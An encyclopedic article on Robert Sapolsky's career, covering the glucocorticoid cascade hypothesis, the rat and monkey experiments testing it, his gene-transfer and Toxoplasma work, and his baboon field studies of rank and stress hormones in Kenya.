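# Robert Sapolsky: his research on stress, his baboon studies and his books

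## Training and the first hypothesis about stress and ageing, 1978–1986

Robert Sapolsky (born 1957) is an American primatologist and neuroendocrinologist (a scientist who studies how hormones and the brain affect each other). At Stanford University he has researched what stress hormones do to brain cells, and for more than two decades he spent part of each year in Kenya measuring the same hormones in wild baboons. He is also a widely read author who argues in his later books that humans have no free will.

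### Training

Sapolsky grew up in Brooklyn and was writing fan letters to primatologists by the age of twelve, according to Stanford Magazine's *Going Wild* (2001). He went to Harvard to study with Irven DeVore, a pioneer of baboon research in the wild. In *A Bozo of a Baboon*, Sapolsky recalls that DeVore had a minor heart attack that year and cancelled his classes, so Sapolsky took an introductory neurobiology course on a whim. The course gave him a way to explain social behaviour and differences in personality through the workings of the brain instead of through evolution. He spent the rest of college unsure whether he was a zoologist or a neurobiologist.

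The question he settled on had room for both. He wanted to know how stress harms the body, and why some individuals stand up to it better than others. Harvard awarded him a degree in biological anthropology in 1978; his adviser there was Melvin Konner, an anthropologist and physician whom he still counted among his main mentors decades later. He then put off graduate school for a year and a half to start his baboon project in Kenya. (Stanford Magazine has him at graduate school from 1977, which does not fit the date of his degree.)

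Sapolsky received his doctorate from Rockefeller University in New York in 1984, with a thesis on the neuroendocrinology of stress and ageing, and then became a postdoctoral researcher at the Salk Institute in California. His choice of laboratory at Rockefeller shaped his later research. His supervisor, Bruce McEwen, had discovered in 1968 that the hippocampus, a brain region needed for forming memories, is full of receptors for adrenal steroids. A receptor is a protein that binds a particular hormone and changes what the cell does in response. Most of the brain's receptors for sex hormones were found in and around the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain already known to control hormones. In his autobiographical essay, *Bruce Sherman McEwen*, McEwen calls the finding in the hippocampus "the big surprise". It raised the possibility that stress hormones act on memory and thought,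 but left open what the receptors did there.

### The stress response, short and long

In *Glucocorticoids, the evolution of the stress-response, and the primate predicament*, Sapolsky (2021) distinguishes two meanings of the word "stress". A stressor is a challenge from outside, or the expectation of one, and the stress response is the body's reaction to it.

When a rat meets a cat, its nerves trigger the release of adrenaline within seconds. A slower chain of hormones starts at the same time. The hypothalamus releases corticotropin-releasing factor into small blood vessels that run to the pituitary gland below it. The pituitary then releases corticotropin into the general bloodstream. When corticotropin reaches the adrenal glands above the kidneys, their outer layer makes and releases glucocorticoids, the steroid hormones at the centre of Sapolsky's work. The main one is corticosterone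 in rats and cortisol in primates, including humans. Researchers call this chain the HPA axis, after the hypothalamus, the pituitary and the adrenals.

Glucocorticoids move energy out of storage and into the blood, where muscles can use it, and they hold back activities such as reproduction that can wait until the danger has passed. Their main purpose is less settled. Sapolsky, Romero and Munck (2000), in *How do glucocorticoids influence stress responses?*, describe two views. One goes back to Hans Selye, the physiologist who made stress a subject of research, and holds that glucocorticoids help the stress response along. The other holds that they restrain it. Both can be true of different tissues at different times, and because glucocorticoids peak minutes after a threat appears, they are well placed to do some of each. A high level does not always indicate stress, because glucocorticoids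 also rise and fall with the animal's daily rhythm. The basal level is the amount in the blood when nothing stressful has just happened.

All of these effects do little harm over an hour but can do serious damage over a year. An animal that keeps drawing on its energy stores wastes muscle and its blood sugar stays high, and one that keeps putting off reproduction has no young. Doctors had seen the effects of long exposure in patients with Cushing's syndrome, whose adrenal glands release too much glucocorticoid over long periods. These patients develop high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, brittle bones, muscle loss and weakened immunity. The resemblance to old age led clinicians to suspect that the hormones play a part in ordinary ageing too. In the extreme case, Pacific salmon release enormous amounts of glucocorticoid as they swim upstream to spawn, and die soon afterwards with damaged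 guts and immune systems. Sapolsky notes that the salmon do not die soon after spawning if experimenters remove their adrenal glands during the migration.

An animal needs to be able to stop the stress response as well as start it. It stops the response by negative feedback: parts of the brain detect glucocorticoids in the blood and, when there is enough, signal the hypothalamus to stop. The hippocampus, one of those parts, has two kinds of receptor for these hormones. One binds them tightly and is already largely occupied at low levels. The other binds them more loosely and fills up only at the daily peak or during stress, so its state indicates whether the level is high.

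In the 1980s, it was unclear how the hippocampus suppresses the release of stress hormones, because its output cells excite their targets rather than inhibit them. *What the hippocampus tells the HPA axis*, a mouse study from 2022, traced a route. Researchers used light to switch on the hippocampal fibres and recorded from the hypothalamic cells that start the hormone chain. The fibres excite an intermediate layer of neurons, which inhibit the hypothalamic cells. Switching on the fibres in living mice reduced the rise in glucocorticoids. Sapolsky did not have this technique early in his career and had to work from the receptors.

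### The rat experiments

Sapolsky started with the stress response of old rats. Their corticosterone rises to about the same peak as a young rat's when a stressor begins, but takes much longer to fall after it ends. Old rats also have fewer neurons and fewer glucocorticoid receptors in the hippocampus. These facts might be connected, since a hippocampus that detects corticosterone poorly should be slow to shut off the stress response. But old rats differ from young ones in many other ways, and it was unclear whether the loss of receptors or the loss of neurons mattered more.

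To separate the two, Sapolsky needed young rats with a full set of neurons but too few receptors. Another of his experiments from the period provided a way to produce them. Cells exposed to high levels of a hormone often make fewer receptors for it, which is called down-regulation. Sapolsky and colleagues found that both stress and injected corticosterone reduced the number of receptors in the hippocampus and the amygdala, a neighbouring region involved in fear, but not in the hypothalamus or the pituitary. Three weeks of daily 5-milligram injections lowered the number about as far as four days had, and it returned to normal within a week of the last injection.

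In 1984, Sapolsky, McEwen and their Rockefeller colleague Lewis Krey published an experiment in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that used such temporary losses. They lowered the number of hippocampal receptors in rats without killing neurons, exposed the rats to a stressor, and tracked their corticosterone after the stressor ended. The rats kept secreting the hormone for too long, as old rats do. Once their receptors had recovered, they ended the response normally again. This recovery makes the experiment persuasive, because the same animals, with the same neurons, lost and regained the ability to end the response as their receptors fell and recovered. The receptors must therefore help to end it. The experiment does not show that the hippocampus is the only part of the body that does so, and the rats with fewer receptors did eventually stop secreting the hormone.

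A few weeks of corticosterone had caused a reversible loss of receptors. In 1985 the same three researchers reported the effects of a longer exposure in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. They injected rats with corticosterone every day for three months, enough to keep the level in the blood near the top of the range that a rat's own adrenal glands can produce, and compared them with untreated rats and aged ones. Like the aged rats, the treated rats had lost many of their hippocampal receptors, and four months after the final injection they had recovered none of them.

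The most likely reason was that the cells carrying the receptors had died. The team gave the rats radioactive corticosterone and used a microscope to look for neurons that had taken it up. They found fewer, above all in CA3, one of the bands of large neurons that make up the hippocampus, and the remaining ones took up less of the hormone. A living neuron that had merely stopped making receptors would also fail to show up, so the team measured the sizes of cell bodies as well. The treated rats had lost cells of the same size as those that disappear in old age, and CA3 contained more small, dark cells the size of the support cells that gather where neurons have been damaged. Together these measurements are fair but indirect evidence of cell death.

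In *Stress and Glucocorticoid Contributions to Normal and Pathological Aging* (2007), Ki Goosens and Sapolsky himself acknowledged a more serious limit on the result. The cell loss appears only if the injections begin while the rats are juveniles. Rats that receive corticosterone only as adults do not show it, even after long exposure. This is a difficulty for a theory about what happens late in life.

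Another experiment from 1985 suggested how glucocorticoids, hormones that rats produce every day, could endanger neurons. In *Glucocorticoids potentiate ischemic injury to neurons*, Sapolsky and Pulsinelli (1985) temporarily cut off the blood supply to rats' brains, as happens in a cardiac arrest. High levels of glucocorticoids, still within the natural range, made the resulting damage worse, and removing the adrenal glands made it milder. Sapolsky had found the same pattern with two poisons, one that overexcites neurons and one that interferes with their metabolism. In a grant summary listed on Grantome, he proposed that glucocorticoids disrupt the way neurons handle energy. On this account, the hormones seldom kill neurons by themselves but leave them less able to survive any further challenge.

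Doctors at the time often gave stroke patients synthetic glucocorticoids to reduce swelling in the brain. If Sapolsky and Pulsinelli's findings in rats also applied to people, the treatment could have been adding to the damage.

### The glucocorticoid cascade hypothesis

In 1986 Sapolsky, Krey and McEwen combined these results in a long review in *Endocrine Reviews*. They proposed that glucocorticoids damage the hippocampus, which then restrains their release less well, causing further damage as the animal ages. They called this the glucocorticoid cascade hypothesis.

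The life of a laboratory rat, which lasts two to three years, illustrates the hypothesis. When the rat is handled roughly at four months, its corticosterone rises sharply, its hippocampus detects the rise, and the level soon falls again. During a bad few weeks it loses some receptors and recovers more slowly from each fright, until the receptors return. By middle age it has been through many such episodes, besides the ordinary daily peaks. Some CA3 neurons, short of energy, have died from minor insults that they might otherwise have survived, and this loss is permanent. Because fewer neurons now detect the hormone, corticosterone stays high for longer after each new stressor, and the extra exposure kills more neurons. At two years the rat cannot end a stress response promptly, and its basal level has started to rise as well. Its memory also suffers, because it needs the hippocampus to find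 its way around a maze.

The loop has two stages. A rat first loses receptors, which it recovers if left undisturbed, and later loses cells permanently. The hypothesis depends on the first stage leading to the second, and the main evidence that it does was the contrast between the results of the three-week and three-month injections.

Much of the idea was older than the review. In 1978 the neuroscientist Philip Landfield and his colleagues had reported that, among ageing rats, those with more corticosterone in their blood had more signs of ageing in the hippocampus. This correlation did not show which came first, since under the hypothesis a failing hippocampus would also raise the hormone. In 1981 Landfield's group removed the adrenal glands, which produce corticosterone, from middle-aged rats. Months later, these rats showed less of the usual deterioration in the hippocampus than rats that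 had kept their glands. This is arguably the best single piece of evidence for the hypothesis, because it directly tests whether removing the hormone slows ageing in the hippocampus. Sapolsky's experiments added evidence that extra hormone speeds up this ageing and that a failing hippocampus in turn raises the hormone.

No one had followed the whole cycle in one group of undisturbed animals from youth to old age. The evidence for each step came from a separate experiment, and several of the steps had been shown only with injections or surgery. In its strongest form, the hypothesis also implies that every rat should end up badly impaired, because every rat secretes corticosterone every day, yet some old rats learn as well as young ones. The hypothesis can account for this if rats differ in their lifetime exposure to the hormone or in how strongly the hippocampus inhibited its secretion to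 begin with. This leads to a further, testable prediction that the old rats with the worst memories should have the most corticosterone and the fewest hippocampal neurons.

The predictions for primates were much the same. If the loop also runs in monkeys and humans, cortisol should rise with age and take longer to fall after a stressor. Long periods of severe stress, Cushing's syndrome and years of treatment with synthetic glucocorticoids should all visibly damage the hippocampus. People with high cortisol should lose their memory sooner. The MacArthur Foundation's *About Robert's Work* mentions Alzheimer's disease, which damages the hippocampus early and heavily, among the conditions to which the research might be relevant.

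There was reason to expect the rat results to apply to primates, since McEwen's group had also found glucocorticoid receptors in the monkey hippocampus and the HPA axis has a similar structure in all vertebrates. There was also reason for doubt, since primates live ten or more times as long as rats, and a process that wore out a rat's hippocampus within two years would have to run far more slowly in a primate. Four years after the review, *Hippocampal damage associated with prolonged glucocorticoid exposure in primates* (1990) still described the question as open.

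## The Stanford laboratory and the test of the hypothesis, from 1987

Sapolsky joined the Stanford faculty in 1987, the year after the glucocorticoid cascade hypothesis appeared. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Sapolsky, Robert M* gives 1987 as the date for his current named chair, but he had finished his doctorate only three years earlier, so it more likely marks his arrival. The MacArthur Foundation also awarded him a fellowship in 1987. He is now the John A. and Cynthia Fry Gunn Professor, with joint appointments in biology, neurology and neurological sciences, and neurosurgery. The National Academy of Sciences elected him a member in 2026, according to Stanford University's *Nine faculty elected to National Academy of Sciences*.

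His laboratory took up the open question of primates, and worked out in more detail how glucocorticoids could harm a neuron.

### Damage in monkeys

The first evidence from primates came from wild-born vervets, a common African monkey, that died suddenly at a primate centre in Kenya. Uno, Tarara and colleagues (1989), including Sapolsky, described their brains in *Hippocampal damage associated with prolonged and fatal stress in primates*. They compared monkeys that had died with stomach ulcers to monkeys that researchers had killed for other purposes. The ulcerated monkeys had enlarged adrenal glands, a sign of long and heavy glucocorticoid release, and many had bite wounds, so their cage-mates had probably been attacking them for months. Neurons in the ulcerated monkeys' hippocampus had degenerated, especially in CA3, as in the rats.

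A monkey that dies of stress has much wrong with it besides its cortisol, so the study could not isolate the hormone's effect. The handling of the brains was also a problem. Fuchs and Flügge (2014), in *Adult Neuroplasticity*, object that too much time passed between the monkeys' deaths and the fixing of the tissue, the chemical treatment that stops decay. Neurons in badly fixed tissue can darken and shrink, which makes them look like dying cells. Lucassen, Pruessner and colleagues (2013), in *Neuropathology of stress*, add that a dead brain can be squashed by its own weight or during removal, and that the damaged part of the hippocampus is especially sensitive to pressure. These objections matter because the comparison monkeys were killed on purpose, and their brains were probably removed soon after death.

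In a second vervet experiment, Sapolsky and colleagues placed a pellet of cortisol in one hippocampus of each of four monkeys and a control pellet of cholesterol in the other. They examined the brains a year later. On the cholesterol side, two of the four monkeys had slightly irregular cell layers. On the cortisol side, all four had at least two of four signs of damage: irregular cell layers, withered dendrites (the branches on which a neuron receives signals), shrunken and condensed cell bodies, and shrunken nuclei. *Hippocampal damage associated with prolonged glucocorticoid exposure in primates* places all of this damage in CA3 and the neighbouring CA2.

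Each animal's two hippocampi were removed at the same time, so slow fixation does not easily explain why one looked worse than the other. That makes this the better of the two studies, though it has only four animals. The pellet in the tissue also probably exposes the nearest neurons to far more cortisol than they would get from the blood. The experiment therefore shows that cortisol can damage a primate's hippocampus, but provides little evidence about whether a stressed monkey's own cortisol does.

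The hypothesis also depended on the primate hippocampus restraining glucocorticoid release. Sapolsky tested this with Stuart Zola-Morgan and Larry Squire, who studied memory in monkeys with surgical brain damage. In *Inhibition of glucocorticoid secretion by the hippocampal formation in the primate* (1991), they reported that monkeys with hippocampal lesions released more cortisol. But surgery destroys much more tissue than ageing does. Lucassen and colleagues point out that the amygdala, the hypothalamus and the pituitary also help restrain the HPA axis, so a modest loss in the hippocampus would not necessarily raise cortisol by much.

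### How glucocorticoids endanger a neuron

Sapolsky's explanation starts with energy. Glucocorticoids reduce glucose uptake in many tissues, including hippocampal neurons. Under ordinary conditions the shortfall is small, and the neurons still have enough energy to function.

During a seizure or a stroke, neurons release large amounts of glutamate, the transmitter that most of them use to excite one another. The surrounding cells have to clear it away, which takes energy. If energy is short, glutamate stays in the gaps between neurons and keeps exciting them, and calcium pours in through the channels that glutamate opens. A neuron must then pump the calcium out, which also takes energy. Calcium that stays inside activates enzymes that cut up the cell's internal scaffolding, and it leads to the formation of oxygen radicals, reactive molecules that damage membranes and proteins. An energy shortage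 therefore exposes the neuron to more glutamate and leaves it less able to remove the calcium that follows.

Stein-Behrens, Mattson and colleagues, including Sapolsky, applied this to living rats in *Stress exacerbates neuron loss and cytoskeletal pathology in the hippocampus* (1994). They used kainic acid, which acts on some of the same receptors as glutamate and sets off seizures. It kills hippocampal neurons by itself, so they tested whether stress would add to the damage. Stress increased both the loss of neurons and the breakdown of the scaffolding in the cells. Like the earlier experiment with interrupted blood supply, this one involved a severe injury that would have killed neurons even without stress.

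The mechanism can explain ageing only if it works without a seizure or a stroke. In *Glucocorticoids and Hippocampal Atrophy in Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, Sapolsky (2000) notes that nobody had tested whether months of exposure to glucocorticoids sensitise neurons to extremely mild insults. Such a test would be hard because an experimenter would have to find insults too mild to have a detectable effect in an untreated animal, then follow their effects for months. Too little hormone can also do harm. Rats with no adrenal glands lose neurons in the dentate gyrus, the part of the hippocampus that passes signals on to CA3.

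### Counting the neurons

Findings about whether neurons had died depended partly on how they were counted. The older method was to count the cells visible in a thin slice of tissue. This count can be distorted if the tissue has shrunk, because the same number of neurons sits closer together, or if the cells have shrunk, because a slice then contains fewer of them. Unbiased stereology, which became widespread in the 1990s, avoids this problem by sampling at regular intervals through the whole structure and estimating the total number of cells in it.

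Bodnoff, Humphreys and colleagues (1995), in *Enduring effects of chronic corticosterone treatment on spatial learning, synaptic plasticity*, gave young and middle-aged rats corticosterone for one or three months, at a dose that matched mild stress. Two weeks after treatment ended, they tested the rats in a water maze, a pool where rats must learn the location of a hidden platform. The treatment impaired learning only in middle-aged rats treated for three months. Six months of high social stress also impaired learning in middle-aged rats, unless the researchers had first removed their adrenal glands and replaced the hormone at a low level. Corticosterone levels of 25 to 32 micrograms per decilitre, the range seen under stress, impaired learning, but levels of 12 to 17 micrograms, about the normal daily peak, did not.

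The results up to this point support Sapolsky's hypothesis, because glucocorticoids impaired a kind of learning that needs the hippocampus, and only in the older animals. But the impaired rats had not lost hippocampal neurons. Their memory must have suffered in some other way, so poor memory in a stressed animal is not evidence that its neurons have died.

The most direct test in primates came four years later. In *Effect of Chronic High-Dose Exogenous Cortisol on Hippocampal Neuronal Number*, Leverenz, Wilkinson and colleagues studied sixteen pigtailed macaques aged 18 to 29, which is elderly for the species. They paired the monkeys by age, sex and weight. For a year, one of each pair ate treats containing cortisol twice a day, at a daily dose of 4 to 6 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the other ate placebo treats. The treatment raised cortisol in the blood, the urine and the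 fluid around the brain. Using unbiased stereology at the end of the year, the team found no difference between the groups in hippocampal volume, neuron density or total neuron number, either overall or in any subfield.

Eight pairs are too few to rule out a small loss, and a year is a short part of a macaque's life. Leverenz and colleagues also limit their conclusion to raised cortisol "in the absence of stress", because their monkeys received the hormone without the frightening events that usually raise it. Still, the hypothesis predicted a loss in old primates after long exposure, and the experiment tested that prediction with a proper count.

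Leverenz and colleagues read the 1990 pellet experiment as showing no loss of neurons either, although Sapolsky's team had reported severe damage in some of the monkeys. The two descriptions are partly compatible, because shrunken nuclei and withered dendrites are signs that cells are sick and perhaps dying, but do not establish that the hippocampus has lost neurons. It is equally misleading to cite the experiment as a demonstration of neuron loss or as a finding that cortisol did nothing.

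Other counts match those in the macaques. In studies that Lucassen and colleagues review, adult rats on very high doses of corticosterone had a smaller CA3 but the same number of neurons in it. Tree shrews, small mammals related to primates, kept their normal number of CA1 and CA3 neurons through long periods of defeat by a dominant animal, despite high cortisol. Dexamethasone, a synthetic glucocorticoid, did however reduce the number of neurons in the CA3 and dentate gyrus of rats. It differs from the natural hormone in how it enters the brain and stays there, so this result bears more on the drug's safety than on the effects of stress.

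It was also unclear whether cortisol could act strongly on the primate hippocampus. Sánchez, Young and colleagues (2000), in *Distribution of corticosteroid receptors in the rhesus brain*, found very few of the looser-binding receptors, which fill up during stress, in the hippocampus of rhesus monkeys. If all primates were like this, much of the rat work would not apply to them. But Patel, Lopez and colleagues (2000), in *Glucocorticoid and mineralocorticoid receptor mRNA expression in squirrel monkey brain*, found high levels of the messenger RNA for this receptor in CA1, CA2 and the dentate gyrus. The human hippocampus has plenty of the receptor in CA1 and the dentate gyrus and less in CA3. In this respect, humans seem closer to rats than rhesus monkeys are. However, most of the reported damage was in CA3, where the receptors are not densest, which is awkward for the hypothesis. The damage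 could still arise indirectly, through glutamate released by the dentate neurons that excite CA3.

### Shrinkage, vulnerability and death

Much of the dispute comes from treating three claims as one: that glucocorticoids temporarily shrink the branches of neurons, that they make neurons less able to survive an injury, and that they kill neurons. In *Stress and Hippocampal Plasticity*, McEwen (1999) urged researchers to distinguish permanent cell loss from reversible atrophy, thirteen years after he co-authored the cascade hypothesis.

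Reversible shrinkage has the best support. After a few weeks of stress or injected hormone, the dendrites of CA3 neurons in rats shrink, then grow back once the stress ends. *The Neurobiological Links between Stress and Traumatic Brain Injury*, a 2022 review, reports a recovery time of 21 days in one rat model. Shorter dendrites have room for fewer connections, which may explain why a stressed animal learns badly even when it has lost no neurons. *Chronic Stress-Associated Depressive Disorders*, a 2025 review, lists the effects of long stress on the hippocampus as shrinking dendrites, lost connections, fewer newly formed neurons and a smaller overall volume, but does not include the death of mature neurons.

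Reviewers also broadly accept that glucocorticoids make neurons more vulnerable, at least in rodents facing a severe injury. *Chronic stress-induced hippocampal vulnerability* rebuilds the theory around this claim as the "glucocorticoid vulnerability hypothesis", in which a history of stress does not destroy the hippocampus but lengthens the period in which some other challenge could. This keeps much of what Sapolsky proposed but drops the idea that damage leads to more damage over the course of ordinary life, without any outside injury.

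The evidence is mostly against the claim that natural glucocorticoids kill neurons. Fuchs and Flügge conclude flatly that stress does not kill them. That is a little too strong, because Sapolsky's early rat results, in which the injections began before adulthood, still need an explanation. But in adult animals, and particularly in primates, careful counts consistently indicate that neurons are not lost.

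### Scans of the human brain

By the 1990s magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) could measure the hippocampus in living people. In a 2000 review, Sapolsky discussed the results for three conditions, of which Cushing's syndrome gives the clearest evidence. Researchers scanned 22 patients at the time of corrective surgery and again an average of 17 months later. The hippocampus had grown by 3 per cent on average and by 10 per cent in one patient, and it grew more in those whose cortisol had fallen further. In one patient surgery failed to lower cortisol, and the hippocampus kept shrinking. High cortisol is very likely the cause of the shrinkage, since a small hippocampus could hardly cause a tumour in the pituitary or the lungs. The recovery also suggests that dead neurons did not account for most of the lost volume.

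The findings on depression looked more worrying. Three studies used scanners sharp enough to distinguish the hippocampus from neighbouring structures, and all three found it 8 to 19 per cent smaller in people with a history of severe depression, some of whom had been well for decades. Sapolsky tentatively concluded that the loss was permanent, and in a companion article, *The Possibility of Neurotoxicity in the Hippocampus in Major Depression*, he suggested that dead neurons might account for part of it. He acknowledged that none of the studies had records of the patients' cortisol while they were ill, and that only about half of depressed people have an overactive HPA axis. But when researchers later counted hippocampal neurons in the brains of depressed people after death, they found about as many as in healthy people.

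Studies of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) reported reductions in hippocampal volume of 5 to 26 per cent, but it was unclear whether the small hippocampus came before or after the trauma. Sapolsky thought the evidence was insufficient to settle this, but gave several reasons to doubt that the small hippocampus came first. Two years later Gilbertson and colleagues (2002), in *Smaller hippocampal volume predicts pathologic vulnerability to psychological trauma*, compared combat veterans with their identical twins, who had never seen combat. The twins of veterans with severe PTSD also had small hippocampi, so at least some of the difference must have existed before the trauma. Several studies had also found lower than normal cortisol in people with PTSD, which makes glucocorticoids an unlikely explanation for any shrinkage after the trauma.

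There is similar uncertainty about Alzheimer's disease. *Chronic stress, cortisol dysregulation, and neurodegenerative vulnerability*, a 2026 review, finds good evidence that lasting high cortisol and a shrunken hippocampus occur together, but describes the causal link as still debated, because a degenerating brain may also disturb the HPA axis.

### Protecting neurons by gene transfer

If neurons die in a seizure or a stroke because they run out of energy, extra energy should save some of them. From the 1990s, Sapolsky's laboratory tried to supply it by giving neurons additional genes. According to a grant summary on Grantome, the plan was to use a herpes simplex virus, which enters neurons readily, to carry one of three genes, each aimed at a different step between energy shortage and cell death. The first codes for a glucose transporter, a protein that brings glucose into the cell. The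 others code for calbindin, which binds calcium, and Bcl-2, which blocks a cell's self-destruction.

In the 1995 experiment described by the Stanford University News Service, Matthew Lawrence, a graduate student, and Rajesh Dash, an undergraduate, injected kainic acid into both sides of the rats' hippocampus. They then injected a virus carrying the glucose transporter gene into one side and a control virus into the other. The transporter protected neurons on the side that received it. The laboratory later cut off the blood supply to part of the brain for an hour. Measured against the uninjured side of the brain, about 67 per cent of the neurons that the virus had reached survived with the transporter gene, and about 33 per cent with the control virus. Results varied widely between rats, and only seven received the transporter.

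A neuron can survive an injury but no longer function. In *Sparing of neuronal function postseizure with gene therapy*, a study from the same laboratory, McLaughlin, Roozendaal and colleagues (2000) criticize nearly all earlier work for counting surviving cells without checking whether they still worked. In their comparison, the glucose transporter and Bcl-2 saved neurons to a similar extent, but the transporter kept them working better. One plausible reason is that Bcl-2 acts late, after much of the damage is done, whereas extra glucose helps from the start.

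The treatment never reached patients. The virus had to be injected into the brain and could reach only a few hundred cells, while a stroke can destroy many millions. Nobody can inject a gene before an unexpected stroke, although in some of the rat experiments the virus still helped when it arrived after the injury had begun. *Gene therapy using viral vectors for acute neurologic insults*, by Sapolsky and Steinberg, described protection in cell cultures and rodents. *Evaluation of Gene Therapy as an Intervention Strategy to Treat Brain Injury*, a 2016 review that also covered other groups' work, was still describing experimental models of stroke. The experiments did support Sapolsky's mechanism, since supplying glucose protected neurons, as he had predicted.

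### Toxoplasma

The laboratory also studied *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite that infects many animals but reproduces sexually only in cats. Earlier work had shown that infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats, which would help the parasite reach a cat. Vyas, Kim and colleagues (2007), with Sapolsky as senior author, reported in *Behavioral changes induced by Toxoplasma infection of rodents are highly specific to aversion of cat odors* that infected rats and mice were otherwise close to normal. The animals could still smell, still learned to fear other things and were no less anxious in general. House, Vyas and Sapolsky (2011) then found that cat odour activated a pathway in the brains of infected male rats that normally responds to a female. Boillat and colleagues (2020) have since challenged the 2007 claim of specificity. Their infected mice were less anxious overall and less wary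 of several kinds of animal, and the effect was larger in mice with more parasite cysts and more brain inflammation.

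## The baboon study in Kenya, from 1978

Sapolsky wanted to study the stress that animals cause one another, as well as the stress an experimenter imposes on laboratory rats, so he needed a wild species living in its own society. He had hoped since childhood to work with mountain gorillas, but he could not expect to anaesthetise them with blowgun darts in a rainforest. He recalls on Civic Science Media that he looked instead for a ground-dwelling species that lived in open country, was in no danger of extinction and had a rear end large enough for him to hit. Savanna baboons met these conditions.

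Baboons also suited his question. Brunner (2007), in *Biology and Health Inequality*, notes that they have plentiful food and few predators in the Serengeti ecosystem, where Sapolsky worked. Marmot and Sapolsky (2014), in *Of Baboons and Men*, add that predators kill low-ranking baboons no more often than high-ranking ones, and that both eat about equally well except during droughts. High-ranking males get almost all the meat, but it makes up less than 1 per cent of their diet. High- and low-ranking males therefore differ mainly in how other baboons treat them.

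A troop has 30 to 150 members. Females stay in the troop where they were born and take a dominance rank (a place in the group's order) just below their mother's. Males leave at puberty and have to establish a rank in another troop. Their rank usually rises as they reach their prime and falls as they age. Most of Sapolsky's findings concern males.

### Field methods

Popular accounts give conflicting dates for the fieldwork. The clearest record is *A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons* (Sapolsky and Share, 2004). Sapolsky observed Forest Troop, a troop of olive baboons in Kenya's Masai Mara reserve, every summer from 1978 to 1986. The project then took only censuses until 1993, when year-round observation began. From 1984, it also followed Talek Troop, about 50 kilometres away. Work was continuing in 2004, and Marmot and Sapolsky later referred to about 30 years of data. That would put the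 end of data collection around 2008, although neither paper gives a final year.

An observer followed one animal at a time for 20 minutes and recorded its feeding, grooming and social behaviour. In the summer-only years, each animal was sampled 45 times per season, on the same spread of times of day as the others. The team worked out rank from who gave way to whom without a fight, for example when one male left his resting place as another approached. They recorded lunges, chases and bites separately so they could compare a male's rank with his aggressiveness.

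The fright of capture raises a baboon's glucocorticoids within minutes, which made basal levels hard to measure. To get them, Sapolsky darted each baboon when it was not looking and drew blood within three minutes of its losing consciousness. He did this between seven and ten in the morning, so that every sample came from the same point in the daily hormone rhythm. He left out animals that were sick or injured, had recently fought, or were guarding a mate.

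### Rank, personality and hormones

*Life at the Top* (Gesquiere and colleagues, 2011) reports that Sapolsky determined the male hierarchy anew in each of seven early seasons. When the hierarchy was stable, low-ranking males had higher basal glucocorticoids than high-ranking ones. In later work he found that they also had higher blood pressure, fewer circulating lymphocytes (a type of white blood cell), and less HDL cholesterol, the kind associated with a lower risk of heart disease. Their cortisol responded sluggishly to a stressor and then took longer to fall, as corticosterone did in his old rats. This resemblance does not show that low-ranking baboons had damage in the hippocampus, which Sapolsky could not examine in living wild animals.

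Poor health can lower a male's rank, so the correlation does not show which came first. Marmot and Sapolsky argue that rank came first, because repeated measurements showed that the unhealthy profile appeared after a male had settled into a low rank. Sapolsky was more cautious in his 2021 review. He wrote that the hormone data from wild primates cannot show the direction of cause, and relied instead on experiments with captive groups, in which researchers can rearrange the animals. The cautious view is better, because a wild male's rank and health both change as he ages.

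The pattern also depended on a stable hierarchy. After an upheaval such as the death of a leading male, males of adjacent rank may swap places daily, and most of the fighting and tension is near the top. In the one unstable season that Gesquiere and colleagues describe, high rank no longer went with low glucocorticoids. Marmot and Sapolsky say that dominant males have the highest cortisol both at such times and in newly formed captive groups before ranks settle.

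Sapolsky found a subtler effect between males of adjacent rank. If the male ranked fifth starts losing encounters to the male ranked sixth, he is probably about to drop a place. If he starts beating the male ranked fourth, he is probably about to rise. Both situations involve similar amounts of fighting, risk of injury and interrupted feeding, but only frequent defeats by the male below went with higher basal cortisol. The threat of losing rank seems to matter more here than the physical effort of the contest.

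Males of the same rank also differed in behavior and cortisol. Dominant males who could tell a threatening rival from one merely passing by had about half as much basal cortisol as those who reacted whenever a rival appeared. Among low-ranking males, those who often picked fights with dominant ones had more cortisol than others of their rank, and those who took out their defeats on a bystander had less. Males who stopped grooming when a higher-ranking male came near without threatening them had higher glucocorticoids whatever their own rank, and the trait was stable over years. Sapolsky reads this as a lasting tendency to see threats that other baboons do not. Alternatively, high glucocorticoids could make a male jumpy.

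### Forest Troop

Forest Troop slept about a kilometre from a tourist lodge, which greatly expanded its open garbage pit in the early 1980s. Another troop lived almost entirely on the refuse. By 1982 many Forest Troop males were going to the pit at dawn, where they had to compete with the resident males for food. The Forest Troop males who went were no higher in rank than those who stayed behind, but they were more aggressive.

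In 1983 infected meat in the garbage pit started an outbreak of bovine tuberculosis. By 1986 the disease had killed most of the garbage-eating troop and every Forest Troop male that fed at the pit, which was 46 per cent of Forest Troop's adult males. No other Forest Troop animal died. Forest Troop now had more than twice as many females per male as before, and its remaining males were the less aggressive ones.

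The survivors were unsurprisingly calmer, but the troop was still behaving the same way in 1993, by which time they had all gone and every adult male had joined after 1986. Sapolsky and Share therefore observed it closely from 1993 to 1996. They compared its ten males with 31 males in Talek Troop from 1993 to 1998, and with 19 males from Forest Troop itself in 1979, 1980 and 1982.

Despite the word "Pacific" in the paper's title, males in the later Forest Troop had aggressive encounters about as often as males in the comparison groups, and their top male kept his position for about as long, roughly a year. But they competed more with males close to them in rank. In the comparison groups, about 80 per cent of dominance encounters were between males more than two ranks apart, which usually means that a high-ranking male is harassing one who poses no threat to him. This share was significantly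 lower in the later Forest Troop. Males there also attacked females less, and they spent more time grooming with females than Talek males did.

Low-ranking males seem to have benefited. Before the outbreak, the lower-ranking half of Forest Troop's males had higher basal glucocorticoid levels than the upper half, but in 1993–1996 they did not. Sapolsky and Share also darted males with a drug that causes anxiety by blocking the brain receptors on which tranquillisers such as Valium act. On other days they darted the same males with an inactive solution. An observer who did not know which dart they had used counted signs of anxiety such as scratching and jaw grinding. The drug made low-ranking Talek males more anxious, but not low-ranking Forest Troop males or high-ranking males in either troop.

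Each of these results lacks one of two needed comparisons, either with Talek or with the earlier Forest Troop. There were no hormone levels from Talek, so Forest Troop's could be compared only with its own from more than a decade earlier, when other conditions may have differed. The reported drug result compares Forest Troop only with Talek. Grooming data were also missing for the early Forest Troop.

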